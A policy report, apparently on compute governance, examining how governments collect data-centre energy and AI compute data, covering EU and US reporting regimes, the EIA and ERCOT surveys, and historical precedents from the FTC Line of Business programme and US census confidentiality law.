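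Parliament and the Council, which represents member-state governments, had two months to object to the rules but could not amend them, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *Comisia Europeană îmbunătățește eficiența energetică și sustenabilitatea centrelor de date din UE*. In Parliament's industry committee on 10 November, the Spanish social democrat Nicolás González Casares called for consumption figures for each facility, according to Miljö & Utveckling's *EU-parlamentariker ifrågasätter datacentersekretess*.

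In a complaint filed on 28 September, the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports took the legal objection to the Aarhus Compliance Committee and accused the Commission of building a "wall of silence" around data centres' energy use. The committee was due to consider in November whether the complaint was admissible, the first stage of the procedure.

Some operators disclose their figures anyway. Hale (2026) reports in *Most data centers are still refusing to say how much water* that 44 of 186 large data centres in the Netherlands gave public electricity figures, while authorities in other member states refused requests for the data. Researchers can't treat those 44 as typical, because operators with efficient or uncontroversial facilities have more reason to disclose their figures.

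### The American survey of cryptocurrency miners

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the US Department of Energy, can require large energy users to answer its surveys. A March 2026 letter posted by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office cites the Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974, which lets the agency require data from facilities engaged in "major energy consumption".

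The agency used this power in January 2024 to survey cryptocurrency miners, companies that earn digital currency by running specialised computers. It had estimated that mining accounted for 0.6% to 2.3% of American electricity use, a range too wide to be much help in planning a power grid.

A new federal survey normally goes through months of public notice and comment under the Paperwork Reduction Act before the White House budget office approves it. The EIA instead asked for emergency approval, arguing that a rising Bitcoin price was encouraging more mining while cold weather strained the grid, and that waiting could therefore harm the public. The budget office approved the request on 26 January, and the EIA ordered 82 mining companies to respond.

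On 22 February, the mining company Riot Platforms and the Texas Blockchain Council, a trade association, sued in federal court in Waco, Texas. They argued that there was no emergency and that the survey would force companies to hand over sensitive business information. The next day, the judge temporarily blocked the survey after finding that the plaintiffs would probably succeed in showing that the emergency approval was unjustified.

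The two sides reached a settlement on 1 March. The EIA agreed to end the emergency survey, destroy the answers it had already received, and allow 60 days of public comment on any replacement. It does not appear to have carried out a replacement survey of miners.

The case ended before any court decided whether the EIA could use the normal procedure to compel computing facilities to report their energy use. The agency therefore kept its power under the 1974 law but lost the data. A future compute survey could fail in the same way if an agency rushed it, since AI developers could afford a lawsuit at least as easily as Bitcoin miners.

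### From voluntary pilots to a national survey

On 25 March 2026, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) launched three voluntary pilot studies of data centres, with online questionnaires in Texas and Washington state and interviews in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. The agency identified 196 companies operating data centres in these regions and planned to ask each about at least one facility (EIA, 2026). The questions covered energy sources, electricity consumption, site characteristics, servers and cooling.

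Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley had asked for a mandatory annual survey. In his reply of 9 April (EIA, 2026), administrator Tristan Abbey called the pilots a necessary step towards one. He said the agency would test a revised questionnaire in at least three more states, finish both rounds by 30 September 2026, evaluate the results and then develop the mandatory survey.

Abbey gave September 30, 2026 as the deadline for the pilot surveys only and set no date for the mandatory survey. Some accounts are less clear. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's announcement of the reply, *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (2026), mentioned a mandatory survey "following completion of its pilot surveys no later than September 30, 2026", and a reader could take that date as the deadline for the mandatory survey.

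Neither the March announcement nor Abbey's letter promised participants confidentiality or made clear whether the agency would publish figures for individual facilities. Abbey wrote that the pilot data could appear in public research reports and white papers, but not as official statistics. As of late November, the agency does not appear to have published any results.

On 27 November, the EIA proposed the national survey, Form EIA-872, which would cover every data centre designed for at least one megawatt of IT equipment. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the agency expects 1,400 responses a year, taking 12,200 hours in total. That is under nine hours per response, whereas the Commerce Department expected each AI developer to spend at least 333 hours on its quarterly reports.

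A campus of several buildings that share power and cooling would count as a facility, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (商傳媒, 2026). This definition suits large AI sites, where one training run may span several buildings.

The public can comment until 26 January 2027, and the EIA plans to run the survey later that year. Voltgrid News points out that the notice doesn't list the questions or state whether companies would have to answer them. Abbey's letter suggests that companies would have to answer.

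The agency would publish only aggregate data on data centres, under the federal law on statistical confidentiality. The section on the Census explains this law and the joint portal for research applications. For power plants, by contrast, the agency collects data on existing and planned plants and their generators through Form EIA-860 (EIA, 2025), and publishes much of it plant by plant. Under the current proposal, anyone could look up the capacity of many gas plants that supply data centres, but not how much electricity a particular data centre uses.

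### Other American proposals and the Texas audit

A bill in Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act (H.R. 9183), would require AI data centres above 50 megawatts to report annually to the Environmental Protection Agency. The agency would post the reports online, except for confidential commercial information, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). Operators would presumably argue that this exception covers electricity use, as Microsoft did in the EU, so the bill's effect would depend heavily on how the agency interpreted the exception.

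The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act would direct the EIA to measure data-centre electricity use explicitly, according to Grist's *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring*. Existing surveys of power companies usually group data centres with other commercial or industrial customers. 商傳媒 reported that Congress passed the act on 1 December and that it requires changes to the agency's Form 861, but the act's passage remains unconfirmed.

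In August 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott paused approvals for large new data centres to connect to the state's grid until regulators completed an audit. The grid operator, ERCOT, sent more than 400 projects a survey of over 250 questions on topics including energy, water and ownership. ERCOT promised to keep individual answers confidential, according to TPR's *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking* (2026).

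Ninety-five percent of the projects in the audit responded. ERCOT then asked for permission to publish each project's energy and water use, noise levels and location. By 3 December, only six projects had indicated they would be open to this, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). ERCOT attributed the low number partly to concerns about exact locations and offered to publish the county instead of the coordinates.

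The EU and Texas both promised confidentiality, but only 36% of facilities reported in the EU, compared with 95% in Texas. The Texas projects could not connect to the grid until regulators finished the audit, which probably did more to secure answers than the promise did. The response to ERCOT's second request suggests that a compute survey would produce very little public data if companies had to consent to publication.

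### From megawatts to FLOP

Suppose a researcher obtained the annual filing for a building that housed the 30,000 chips from the first section's invented training run. The operator reports 368,000 megawatt-hours of electricity and a PUE of 1.2. The researcher could estimate the building's compute in four steps:

1. Energy for IT equipment: 368,000 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 307,000 megawatt-hours
2. Average power: 307,000 ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 35 megawatts
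3. Number of chips: 35 megawatts ÷ 1.17 kilowatts per chip ≈ 30,000
4. Compute in a year: 30,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × (3.15 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP

The 1.17 kilowatts cover a chip and its share of the servers and network. The figure is invented but realistic, since Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI, 1.9 gigawatts for the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips, is about 1.1 kilowatts per chip.

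The result is an estimate of all the computing done in the building in a year, and the hypothetical training run accounts for less than a tenth of it. From the electricity figure alone, the researcher couldn't tell whether the company had trained one model above 10^26 FLOP, ten models below it, or no model at all.

Chips also use electricity for inference, which means running finished models for users. If inference took up 60% of the chips' time, only about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP would remain for training and experiments. Neither the EU's indicators nor the topics the EIA listed for its pilots separate training from inference. Monthly or daily data might help, because a large training run tends to draw steady power for weeks, while inference rises and falls with customer demand. An annual total hides this pattern.

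A researcher who knows only a data centre's capacity has to guess how much of it the site uses. A Harvard-led study of 403 large American data centres estimated their electricity use by multiplying each site's capacity by the hours in a year and an assumed load, according to Tom's Hardware's *403 hyperscale US data centers used staggering 82 Terawatts of electricity*. The Vanguard USA's *Study* gives a central estimate of 82 TWh and a range of 68 to 99 TWh, depending on the load. With an average capacity of 39.9 megawatts, the sites would have used about 141 TWh at full power, so the range corresponds to loads of about 48 to 70%.

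Metered consumption, which the EU collects and the EIA plans to collect, removes that uncertainty. But it doesn't show how much useful calculation the chips performed, since a chip waiting for data still draws power. Changing the 40% in the last step to 30% or 50% gives a range of 2.8 to 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP. If the researcher also knew the chips' efficiency only to within a factor of two, the range would widen to 1.4 to 9.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

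Leasing makes it harder to link a data centre to an AI developer. The data-centre operator files the report, but the developer may share the building with other tenants and rent space from several operators. To estimate one developer's compute, a researcher would need to know who leased which machines and when. Companies rarely publish this, and neither regime would release it.

Researchers also have to check where an electricity figure came from. The best-known American estimates, from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, put data centres' use at about 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026). The laboratory's latest update, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), calculates electricity use from equipment shipments and modelled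 power draw per device. Using its total to estimate the number of chips would therefore mostly recover the report's own assumptions. Form EIA-872 would be more useful for this purpose because it would collect data from the facilities themselves.

Power data, like Epoch AI's totals for whole companies, are better for setting an upper limit on a training run's compute than for measuring it. Suppose a developer told a regulator that it had trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 60 days, using only the building in the example. At 40% utilisation, the 30,000 chips could have performed only about 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP in that time, so the regulator would know that the company had either used other machines or made a mistake. The European Commission receives both the facility data and the AI Act notifications, so it could attempt this check for models trained in the EU if the company identified the building.

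Both reporting thresholds are far below the scale of the largest training runs. At 1.17 kilowatts per chip, the EU threshold of 500 kilowatts corresponds to about 430 chips and the proposed American threshold of one megawatt to about 860. The cluster threshold in the abandoned Commerce Department rule corresponds to 100,000 chips at the example's rated speed, which would draw 117 megawatts. Complete facility data would therefore include nearly every site capable of a very large training run, but researchers would need other information to identify the sites where one took place.

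## The Federal Trade Commission's Line of Business survey, 1974 to 1977

The Line of Business survey, run by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer law, made more than 400 of the largest manufacturers break down their sales, costs, profits, advertising and research spending by industry. In 1980 the FTC began to let outside economists study the companies' confidential answers and publish the results, which no AI reporting regime described so far allows. Many of the companies fought the survey in court for years, and the FTC stopped after collecting four full years of data.

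### Why company accounts were not enough

During the 1960s, many large American companies bought businesses in unrelated industries. A tyre company might also make chemicals and frozen food, but publish a single profit figure for everything. Economists could no longer use company accounts to find out whether food manufacturers earned unusually high profits. Epoch AI's compute totals for whole companies have a similar limitation.

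The FTC began work on the survey form in 1970 and tried it on 345 companies for 1973. In August 1975, it ordered about 450 companies to report for 1974, according to the D.C. Circuit appeals court's 1978 decision in *Appeal of FTC Line of Business Report Litigation*. The form had four parts, in which a company identified itself and its subsidiaries, described its lines of business, gave revenues, costs, profits and assets for each line, and reconciled these figures with its published accounts. Every company used the same 260 or so manufacturing categories, so the FTC could compare one company's paint business with another's. Companies could estimate figures that their books lacked.

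The form also separated advertising from other selling costs, and research that a company paid for itself from research it billed to the government or other customers. These are the numbers of companies and lines of business in the data, as given by Scott (2013), in *The U.S. Federal Trade Commission's Line of Business Program and Innovation Research*:

| Year | Companies | Lines of business |
|---|---|---|
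| 1974 | 437 | 3,992 |
| 1975 | 471 | 4,198 |
| 1976 | 466 | 4,243 |
| 1977 | 456 | 4,337 |

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act already let the FTC order companies to file reports on their "organization, business, conduct, practices, management", so the agency did not need a new statute. It could ask a federal court to enforce the order.

### The companies go to court

After receiving the 1974 orders, 180 companies asked the FTC to withdraw them (a later court decision gives the number as 150). The FTC refused and sued the companies that still would not file. A district court ruled for the FTC in 1977, and the D.C. Circuit upheld that ruling in 1978.

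The companies argued that the FTC should have gone through the formal procedure for making regulations before running the survey, though they did not dispute its power to run one. The appeals court held that an order to file a report is an investigative act, like a subpoena, and does not need that procedure. The FTC had nevertheless published the form for comment, held a public hearing and obtained approval from the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. The survey of cryptocurrency miners, which skipped the normal review, was less successful.

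The court also found the data reasonably relevant to the FTC's work. A company that objected to the burden had to show that compliance threatened to disrupt its normal operations, and none had. The court found the companies' fears about confidentiality premature because the FTC had not yet published anything, and held that such fears would not have excused them from filing. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

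The dispute over cost is harder to settle. GAO (1979) reported the FTC's estimate that an average company would spend 960 hours and $24,000 a year on the form. Of 30 companies that had already filed for 1974, 17 answered an FTC survey and reported costs of $1,500 to $100,000. Five companies in the litigation estimated costs of $150,000 to $3 million. The district court found no support for the highest estimate and thought the others were also too high, apparently because the companies had assumed they had to supply better data than the form required.

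F. M. Scherer, who directed the FTC's Bureau of Economics from 1974, later recalled the head of accounting at one of the companies that objected most loudly saying privately that a bright new MBA could fill in the form in less than a week. The FTC's own estimate was 960 hours, or about 24 weeks of full-time work, so if it was right, less than a week can't have been typical. The FTC's figure is almost three times the Commerce Department's lowest estimate for an AI developer. But the district court judged even the most extravagant estimates trivial compared with these companies' operating budgets, and the companies never showed otherwise.

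### What the FTC promised

Congress first limited the use of the reports through the FTC's budget. For fiscal years 1975 to 1977, it barred the FTC from paying any employee who used the reports for anything but statistics, published figures that identified a company, or showed the reports to anyone other than sworn officers and employees. These provisions lapsed in September 1977 and did not cover the 1977 reports, so the FTC postponed the filing deadline while it wrote its own rules. The *Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act of 1980* then made the protection permanent by restricting use of the information to "statistical purposes" and requiring the FTC to gather evidence for law enforcement separately.

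The survey had statistical confidentiality, which the AI reporting regimes lack, but the FTC still planned to use industry totals to choose industries for antitrust investigations. A company in a very profitable industry could therefore expect attention from investigators even if they never saw its report. According to the *FTC Bureau of Economics History* (2018), companies had some reason to fear this, because the FTC's antitrust programme at the time relied heavily on industry structure and a project to select cases with the data continued into the early 1980s.

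Eight oil companies and the food manufacturer General Mills were already defending FTC cases and feared that the agency's lawyers would read their reports. The D.C. Circuit said that their objection concerned how the FTC might use the data and could not stop the agency from collecting them. This precedent is unfavorable to an AI developer facing an enforcement agency, because the developer would have to report its data before contesting their use.

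The companies also warned that competitors might use published industry totals to work out a single company's figures. The 1974 data covered 3,992 lines of business in 273 categories, 14 of them outside manufacturing. The average total therefore combined about 15 reports, though some categories must have had far fewer. The FTC's rules prohibited totals that would identify a company, and the agency invited companies to explain in advance which of their figures were especially exposed. The Commerce Department's entire quarterly survey of AI developers might have been no larger than one average FTC category.

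### Economists as temporary employees

The law allowed only sworn employees to examine the reports, so the FTC hired outside economists as "special employees", a form of temporary appointment. Access began in January 1980, when the first complete set of data was ready. Researchers went through these steps:

1. The economist proposed a topic, and an FTC committee assessed its relevance and the research methods.
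2. The economist signed confidentiality agreements and declared any financial interests and outside jobs. The FTC withheld reports from companies to which the economist's consulting work might be relevant.
3. The economist analysed the data under FTC supervision and could keep none of them after leaving.
4. FTC economists reviewed the resulting paper, and the programme's manager certified that it did not identify any company's data.
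5. The FTC's chairman and other officials approved the paper's release.

Alcoa, General Motors, 3M and Union Carbide sued to end this access. They argued that Congress had meant only regular employees to have it, and that economists who also advised law firms and companies could not help using what they had learned. In *Aluminum Co. of America v. FTC* (1984), the federal district court in Manhattan ruled for the FTC. The judge reasoned that the agency could not keep full-time experts on every relevant subject, and noted that the companies had cited no case of misuse by a special employee. Four years without a known breach is reassuring about leaks but is weaker evidence on consulting, because nobody could easily detect that confidential figures had influenced an economist's advice.

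Another weakness of the clearance procedure was that officials checked a paper's quality as well as its confidentiality, and an unsatisfactory paper would not go forward for release. An agency could use such a review to block findings it disliked. The published results don't suggest that the FTC did so, since some of them undercut a common argument for strict merger control, although the leaders who took over in 1981 may have welcomed those results. Checking only for identifiable data would have protected the companies equally well.

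By May 1984, outside economists had written or begun 20 to 30 papers. In the later 1980s and early 1990s, about 20 researchers had access, with five or six active at any one time. They were unpaid by then, though the FTC still provided some computing facilities.

### What the data showed

Scott examined whether a company's research spending depends mainly on its industry or on the company itself. He compared research spending as a share of sales across 3,387 lines of business at 473 companies. Company effects, industry effects and the interaction between them together explained about half of the variation, in roughly equal parts. Companies therefore seem to have their own research policies, beyond what their industries would predict. Scott could not have found this with company-wide accounts, because his method requires data on the same company in several industries and on several companies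 in the same industry.

Scherer used the data to trace which industries benefit from research. He and his assistants examined more than 15,000 patents and recorded which industry had produced each invention and which industries would use it. He then reassigned research spending from the industries that paid for it to those that used the results, because a company that makes better looms, for example, may raise productivity mainly in textiles. The reassigned figures explained differences in productivity growth between industries better than the original ones, once he took account of the quality of the output data.

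For their 1987 book on mergers, David Ravenscraft and Scherer linked the survey to records of acquisitions. Ordinary company accounts combine an acquired business with the rest of its buyer's operations, but the survey let them compare acquired lines of business with others. According to Scott, they found no evidence that joining a larger parent company stimulated research, and extraordinary technological effort did not explain any faster growth in the acquired lines.

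Studies from the 1960s and 1970s had found higher profits in industries with few large sellers, which many economists took as a sign of collusion. The survey's most politically important finding was that its better data did not reliably show this pattern. FTC economists concluded that any remaining link probably reflected efficient or dominant large companies, although the *FTC Bureau of Economics History* notes that a former director of the bureau might dispute that reading. Scott argues that this research contributed to the Reagan administration's more relaxed merger policy. If he is right, companies that had fought the survey for fear of antitrust cases benefited from it.

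### Could anyone trust the accounts?

Critics, including the economist George Benston, doubted that profit figures for a single line of business meant much. Suppose a company sells $300 million of chemicals and $100 million of paint. Before the $20 million cost of a shared head office, chemicals earn $40 million and paint earns $10 million. If the company divides the head-office cost in proportion to sales, paint bears $5 million and makes a 5% profit. If it divides the cost equally, paint bears $10 million and makes no profit. The company can also shift profit between the two by changing the price its chemicals division charges its paint division.

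The programme's defenders replied that the form disclosed these problems. Companies reported shared costs separately from costs they could trace to a line, and stated how they priced internal sales. Shared costs averaged 14% or less of selling and administrative expenses, and transfers to other lines averaged less than 6% of a manufacturing line's combined sales and transfers. William Long, the programme's manager, repeated studies with different ways of dividing the shared costs and got essentially the same results. Ravenscraft ran a similar check for internal prices, and his results held when he controlled for the transfers.

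The paint example shows that the critics were right about any single line. The defenders have the better case for statistical comparisons across thousands of lines, although most of these tests came from people who ran the programme or depended on its data. GAO complained that strict confidentiality prevented anyone outside the FTC from assessing the data's reliability, and proposed to wait for the published reports. The FTC partly solved that problem by letting in outside economists from 1980.

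### Why the FTC stopped

Because of the litigation, the data were old before anyone could use them. In April 1979, almost four years after the FTC ordered the 1974 reports, it had not published any results. The report for 1974 came out in 1981. The last of the five reports, counting the one for the 1973 trial, was the *Annual Line of Business Report 1977*, which came out in 1985.

In 1981, the FTC suspended further collection until it had weighed the costs and benefits. Its staff argued that better information would help businesses enter industries where profits were high. The Bureau of Economics' new leaders countered that publishing industry profits would discourage innovation by attracting imitators and reducing its rewards. They dismissed the data's research value largely on the basis of a critical survey by a consultant working for three law firms that led the opposition.

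The staff found little evidence of harm to innovation, and no company had mentioned it in comments to the FTC in 1982. Scherer objected that the leaders had ignored the time an imitator needs to catch up. The publication delays weaken both sides' arguments, since profits from 1977 would have been a poor guide for anyone entering an industry in 1985, whether as a useful competitor or an imitator. A regular survey without lawsuits might have been much faster, but the FTC never ran one. Long recommended resuming collection with a lighter burden on companies, but the Commission voted against it on 11 April 1984.

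Research continued for several years, but demand for access faded as the data aged. Scherer concluded that Congress should probably not rebuild the programme at the FTC, because mixing analysis with law enforcement had biased the agency's work and fearful companies could easily delay it. He preferred an independent agency that collected business data and had no enforcement duties. Such an agency would also suit compute reporting, although the EU has given both data collection and enforcement to the AI Office.

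Congress did not create such an agency, but in 2008 the National Science Foundation introduced a confidential survey that requires about 40,000 companies to report their research spending by line of business. Researchers can link the responses to the Census Bureau's records on factories, which approved academics use in the bureau's supervised research centres.

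## The US Census: secrecy by law and supervised research access

The US Census Bureau is close to the kind of agency Scherer wanted for business data. It collects confidential information from companies, has no power to regulate or prosecute them, and lets approved outside researchers analyse their individual answers. Congress built up the legal protection for those answers over most of the twentieth century but suspended it once.

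### The bargain in Title 13

Title 13 of the US Code governs the Census Bureau, which runs an economic census in years ending in 2 and 7. Companies have to answer it, and section 224 sets a fine of up to $500 for refusing and up to $10,000 for a deliberately false answer. In return, section 9 forbids officials to use the answers for anything but statistics, to publish figures that identify a company, or to let anyone except sworn staff see an individual report. An official who discloses an answer can go to prison for up to five years. Title 13 punishes a leak much more severely than a refusal, unlike the Defense Production Act, which punishes both alike.

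*Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data* (Anderson and Seltzer, 2009) traces the census secrecy rule to a dispute within one government department. In the early 1900s, the Bureau of Corporations, which investigated large companies, asked to see manufacturers' census forms. The secretary in charge of both bureaus ordered the census director to open them. The director refused because he had promised companies secrecy, and the cabinet supported him. Congress put the promise into law in 1909, but only for businesses' answers, and extended it to individuals in 1929. Before the extension, officials used people's answers to the 1910 census to prosecute men who had not registered for the First World War draft.

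### The wartime suspension

In March 1942, Congress suspended census secrecy through Section 1402 of the Second War Powers Act, which let any federal agency ask the Secretary of Commerce for census records "for use in connection with the conduct of the war". The FBI had sought a similar power in 1939, but the census director, William Lane Austin, opposed it and President Roosevelt agreed to drop the bill. In early 1941 the administration forced Austin to retire. His successor, J. C. Capt, promoted the 1942 change.

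The Bureau's leaders later generally denied that it had released data on individuals. Anderson and Seltzer could not find the relevant correspondence in the Bureau's archived records, so they searched the files of the Commerce Department's chief clerk. They documented nine episodes involving business data between August 1942 and November 1945. Five concerned lists of company names and addresses, which the Treasury, for example, wanted for sending war-bond posters to shops. The other four concerned production figures for individual plants, apparently mostly for wartime planning and procurement. The Commerce Department agreed to every request except one from the Tennessee Valley Authority, which withdrew it because a trade association had gathered much of the data privately.

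Nine is a minimum. Other letters show that three agencies made at least 31 requests in about three months of 1942.

The two researchers also found that in 1943, after a reported threat to the President, the Bureau gave the Secret Service a list of Japanese Americans in the Washington area. The list contained names, addresses, ages, sex, citizenship status and occupations, according to The Honolulu Advertiser. It covered 76 people, according to the New York Sun's *Census Bureau Aided Internment Of Japanese, Researchers Say*.

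Fordham University reported that the researchers concluded the Bureau broke no law, because the 1942 Act permitted such disclosures. This is a serious weakness of any legal promise of secrecy, since Congress can change the law after people have answered. The business disclosures seem to have done little harm, and companies generally accepted them, but the people on the Secret Service's list had no such choice. Section 1402 lapsed in March 1947, and the 1929 rules applied again.

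### A promise without a statute

The Federal Reports Act, also from 1942, remained in force after the war. It let one agency pass confidential answers to another if the second agency had authority, backed by criminal penalties, to collect the same information. Government statisticians saw this as a way to spare companies duplicate forms. The Justice Department argued that its power to subpoena documents qualified it to receive the answers.

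The dispute came to a head in 1957, when the Justice Department was investigating the major oil companies for price fixing after the Suez crisis had pushed up petrol prices. It asked for the companies' answers to the Bureau of Mines' voluntary surveys, which let them choose confidentiality by ticking a box. The bureau's director warned that the statistics would be worthless if even one large company stopped answering. His superiors at the Interior Department first supported him, then gave in and opened the files to the Justice Department.

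Officials responsible for statistical standards decided not to protest publicly. "The fewer people who know about this Interior case the better", one of them wrote. In 1960, the judge acquitted the companies after hearing only the prosecution's evidence. Anderson and Seltzer found no sign that the survey data played a part in the trial.

The Census Bureau was able to refuse similar requests in the same years because Title 13 specifically protected its records, while the Bureau of Mines had little more than the promise on its form. This is a reason for caution about assurances an agency gives on its own authority, as the Bureau of Industry and Security did in one of its surveys.

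### St. Regis and the companies' own copies

When the Census Bureau refused to open its files, the FTC demanded the companies' own copies of their census forms. The Bureau had sent each company a spare form marked "Keep this copy for your files".

The FTC could have used its own powers to ask for the same information. Ed Goldfield, a Census Bureau official at the time, later recalled that the FTC's staff preferred the census form because they expected a company to have filled it in honestly, trusting the guarantee of secrecy. They thought an answer given to the FTC would be more like a company testifying against itself.

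In *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that the FTC could demand a company's own copies of its census reports. The agency was investigating whether St. Regis had broken antitrust law by buying other companies. St. Regis refused to hand over its copies, citing the Bureau's statement that the report "cannot be used for purposes of taxation, investigation or regulation". Justice Tom Clark wrote that section 9 restricted only the officials who received the reports and did not protect a copy in the company's own files. The Bureau's promise on the form could not extend the statute's protection. The Court also upheld fines of $100 a day for ignoring the FTC's orders, about $57,000 in total.

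The Solicitor General, representing the government, had told the Court that on balance the copies should stay confidential. Justice Hugo Black, dissenting, pointed out that the Census Bureau does not tax, investigate or regulate anyone, so its promise of confidentiality meant little unless it bound the agencies that do. Black's reading is closer to what a company would have understood when it filled in the form, while Clark's is closer to the words of the statute, which he acknowledged Congress could change.

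Congress considered doing so at hearings on 31 July and 1 August 1962, recorded in the House Committee on Post Office and Civil Service's *Confidentiality of Census Reports* (1962). Emanuel Celler, who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, instead wanted to give antitrust investigators the original forms as well. He thought it absurd for departments of the same government to hide evidence of lawbreaking from each other. Richard Scammon, the census director, replied that without secrecy companies would file "just as dubious a set of reports as the imagination of man can devise".

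Scammon was defending his agency, but he had some evidence. In June 1961, while the case was pending, he wrote that reports from some of the largest companies were missing from a few of the Bureau's basic series. Congress accepted his argument, and a law of 15 October 1962 made retained copies immune from legal process and barred their use as evidence without the company's consent.

The amendment protects only the form, so the FTC can still order a company to report the same sales figures from its accounts. Likewise, if AI developers reported training compute to the Census Bureau, a regulator with its own legal powers could still ask them for the number directly.

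In *Baldridge v. Shapiro* (1982), local governments that disputed their population counts sought the Census Bureau's address lists. The U.S. Supreme Court held that Title 13 protected the lists from pre-trial discovery and freedom-of-information requests. Bureau officials therefore do not weigh the public interest in each case, unlike the European Commission, which must do so when someone requests a document under the EU's access law.

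### A confidentiality law for other agencies

Title 13 covers only the Census Bureau, so other agencies, including the EIA, could still be made to hand over companies' answers. Around the time of the Gulf crisis of 1990, the Justice Department asked the EIA for oil companies' answers for another price-fixing investigation. The EIA refused. In March 1991, the Justice Department decided that the EIA had to give individual companies' data to any federal agency that requested them for official use, including law enforcement.

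The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2002 covers information that any agency collects under a pledge of confidentiality for exclusively statistical purposes. Nobody may use that information in identifiable form for any other purpose without the respondent's informed consent. A statistical purpose means describing or analysing groups without identifying their members. Regulation, law enforcement and any other decision about a particular respondent are non-statistical purposes. Wilful disclosure carries up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both.

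Any federal agency may make this pledge, but only recognised statistical agencies and units, such as the Census Bureau and the EIA, may appoint outside researchers as "agents" with access to the data. The Bureau of Industry and Security is not a recognised statistical agency or unit. It could apparently have surveyed AI developers under this law, but it could not then have used the answers in export control or let academics see them.

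The law protects answers but does not require anyone to give them, so the EIA would also have to use its power under the 1974 energy law to make data centres respond.

Congress re-enacted the 2002 law as part of the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018, which also required statistical agencies to create a common way to apply for confidential data. Before the 2018 act, Anderson and Seltzer doubted whether officials could resist sustained pressure if another department cited an important enough public purpose. Their doubt seems reasonable because, although the law is much clearer than the Federal Reports Act, Congress could suspend it, as it suspended the census rules in 1942.

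### How a researcher reaches the data

An economist who wants to know whether manufacturers that adopt AI grow faster has to follow the same companies over time. The Census Bureau's Annual Business Survey has covered about 300,000 companies in most years, and its subjects have included AI, but the published tables can't be used to follow individual companies.

The individual answers are available through the Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, secure rooms that the Bureau runs with universities and other partners. Nagaraj and Tranchero (2023), in *How Does Data Access Shape Science?*, describe the procedure at the centres, and the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Agency Information Collection Request for Comments* (2026) describes the application portal. The economist would go through these steps:

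1. **Application.** The economist searches a joint catalogue of confidential datasets and applies through a single website. The form asks for the research team, funding, timetable, research questions, literature review, methods and expected output. It also asks why public data are not enough.
2. **Review.** The agency that owns the data examines the project's merits, feasibility and risk of disclosure. For Census data, the project must also benefit the Bureau's own programmes. The agency can approve the application, reject it or ask for a revision.
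3. **Clearance.** After approval, the economist leaves the portal and deals with the agency directly. The Bureau runs a security check and grants Special Sworn Status. The economist takes an oath of secrecy and becomes subject to the same penalties as a Census employee.
4. **Analysis.** The economist works at a terminal in a room with controlled doors, cameras and a Census employee on site. The data stay on the Bureau's servers.
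5. **Release.** Bureau staff check every result for the risk that it reveals a respondent's data. Only then can the economist take it out of the centre.

The second step requires a benefit because Title 13 allows access only to help the Bureau with its work. Researchers have met this requirement by improving old datasets and building new ones. For instance, they helped redesign a database that follows businesses over time and create a survey of management practices.

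The Bureau also recruits academics to help write its survey questions. *Measuring Artificial Intelligence Use by Businesses* (Dinlersoz, Foster and colleagues, 2025) reports that Erik Brynjolfsson and Kristina McElheran helped with the 2018 questions on advanced technologies, and Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo with the 2019 questions on automation. These questions concern the use of AI, not the compute used to train it.

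Sworn status is the same legal device as the FTC's "special employees", but in its final review, the Census Bureau checks the paper for disclosure of confidential data, not for quality.

### Waiting, fees and residence

The portal is meant to save researchers from filling in a different application for each agency. It holds no data, and researchers must still complete separate security paperwork. The EIA expects only 20 people a year to complete its security paperwork, at about five hours per person.

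The EIA's notice commits agencies to decide "within a prompt timeframe" but does not specify a number of weeks. At the Census centres, researchers have generally had to allow six months or more between proposing a project and starting work, and the agencies do not appear to publish a current average. The American Economic Association (2024) warned that the system was changing so quickly that specific facts could soon be out of date.

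Several institutions often share the cost of a centre. Usually, their own researchers pay nothing and other researchers pay $15,000 to $20,000 a year.

The Census Bureau has generally accepted foreign researchers who have lived in the United States for three of the past five years. The EIA is stricter and requires anyone who uses its confidential data at its Washington headquarters to affirm that they are a US citizen. If the EIA applied that rule to its data-centre survey, many AI researchers at American universities could not use the survey responses at headquarters.

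The Bureau began allowing remote work for some projects in 2019 and expanded this during the pandemic, but not for records from the tax authority. Much of its business data draws on tax records, so people who study companies are among those most likely to need the secure room.

### What the centres did for economics

Nagaraj and Tranchero used the spread of the centres to measure how access to confidential data affects research. The Bureau originally admitted researchers only at its headquarters near Washington. It then opened 31 centres around the country at different times between 1994 and 2019. An economist whose university got one could use the data without travelling.

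The study followed 10,060 American economists who did mainly empirical work, from 1990 to 2019. About 79% never had a centre at their institution. The study compared changes in the publications of economists who gained local access with changes among those who had not. It allowed for lasting differences between individuals and for separate trends among universities of different research strength.

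| Outcome per economist per year | Average | Change with local access |
|---|---|---|
| Papers using the confidential data | 0.005 | Up 0.006, or 116 to 118% |
| Papers citing research that used the data | 0.041 | Up 26 to 42% |
| Papers in leading journals | 0.126 | Up 0.023, or 18% |
| Papers weighted by the citations they receive | 4.9 | Up 1.24 to 1.71, or 25 to 35% |

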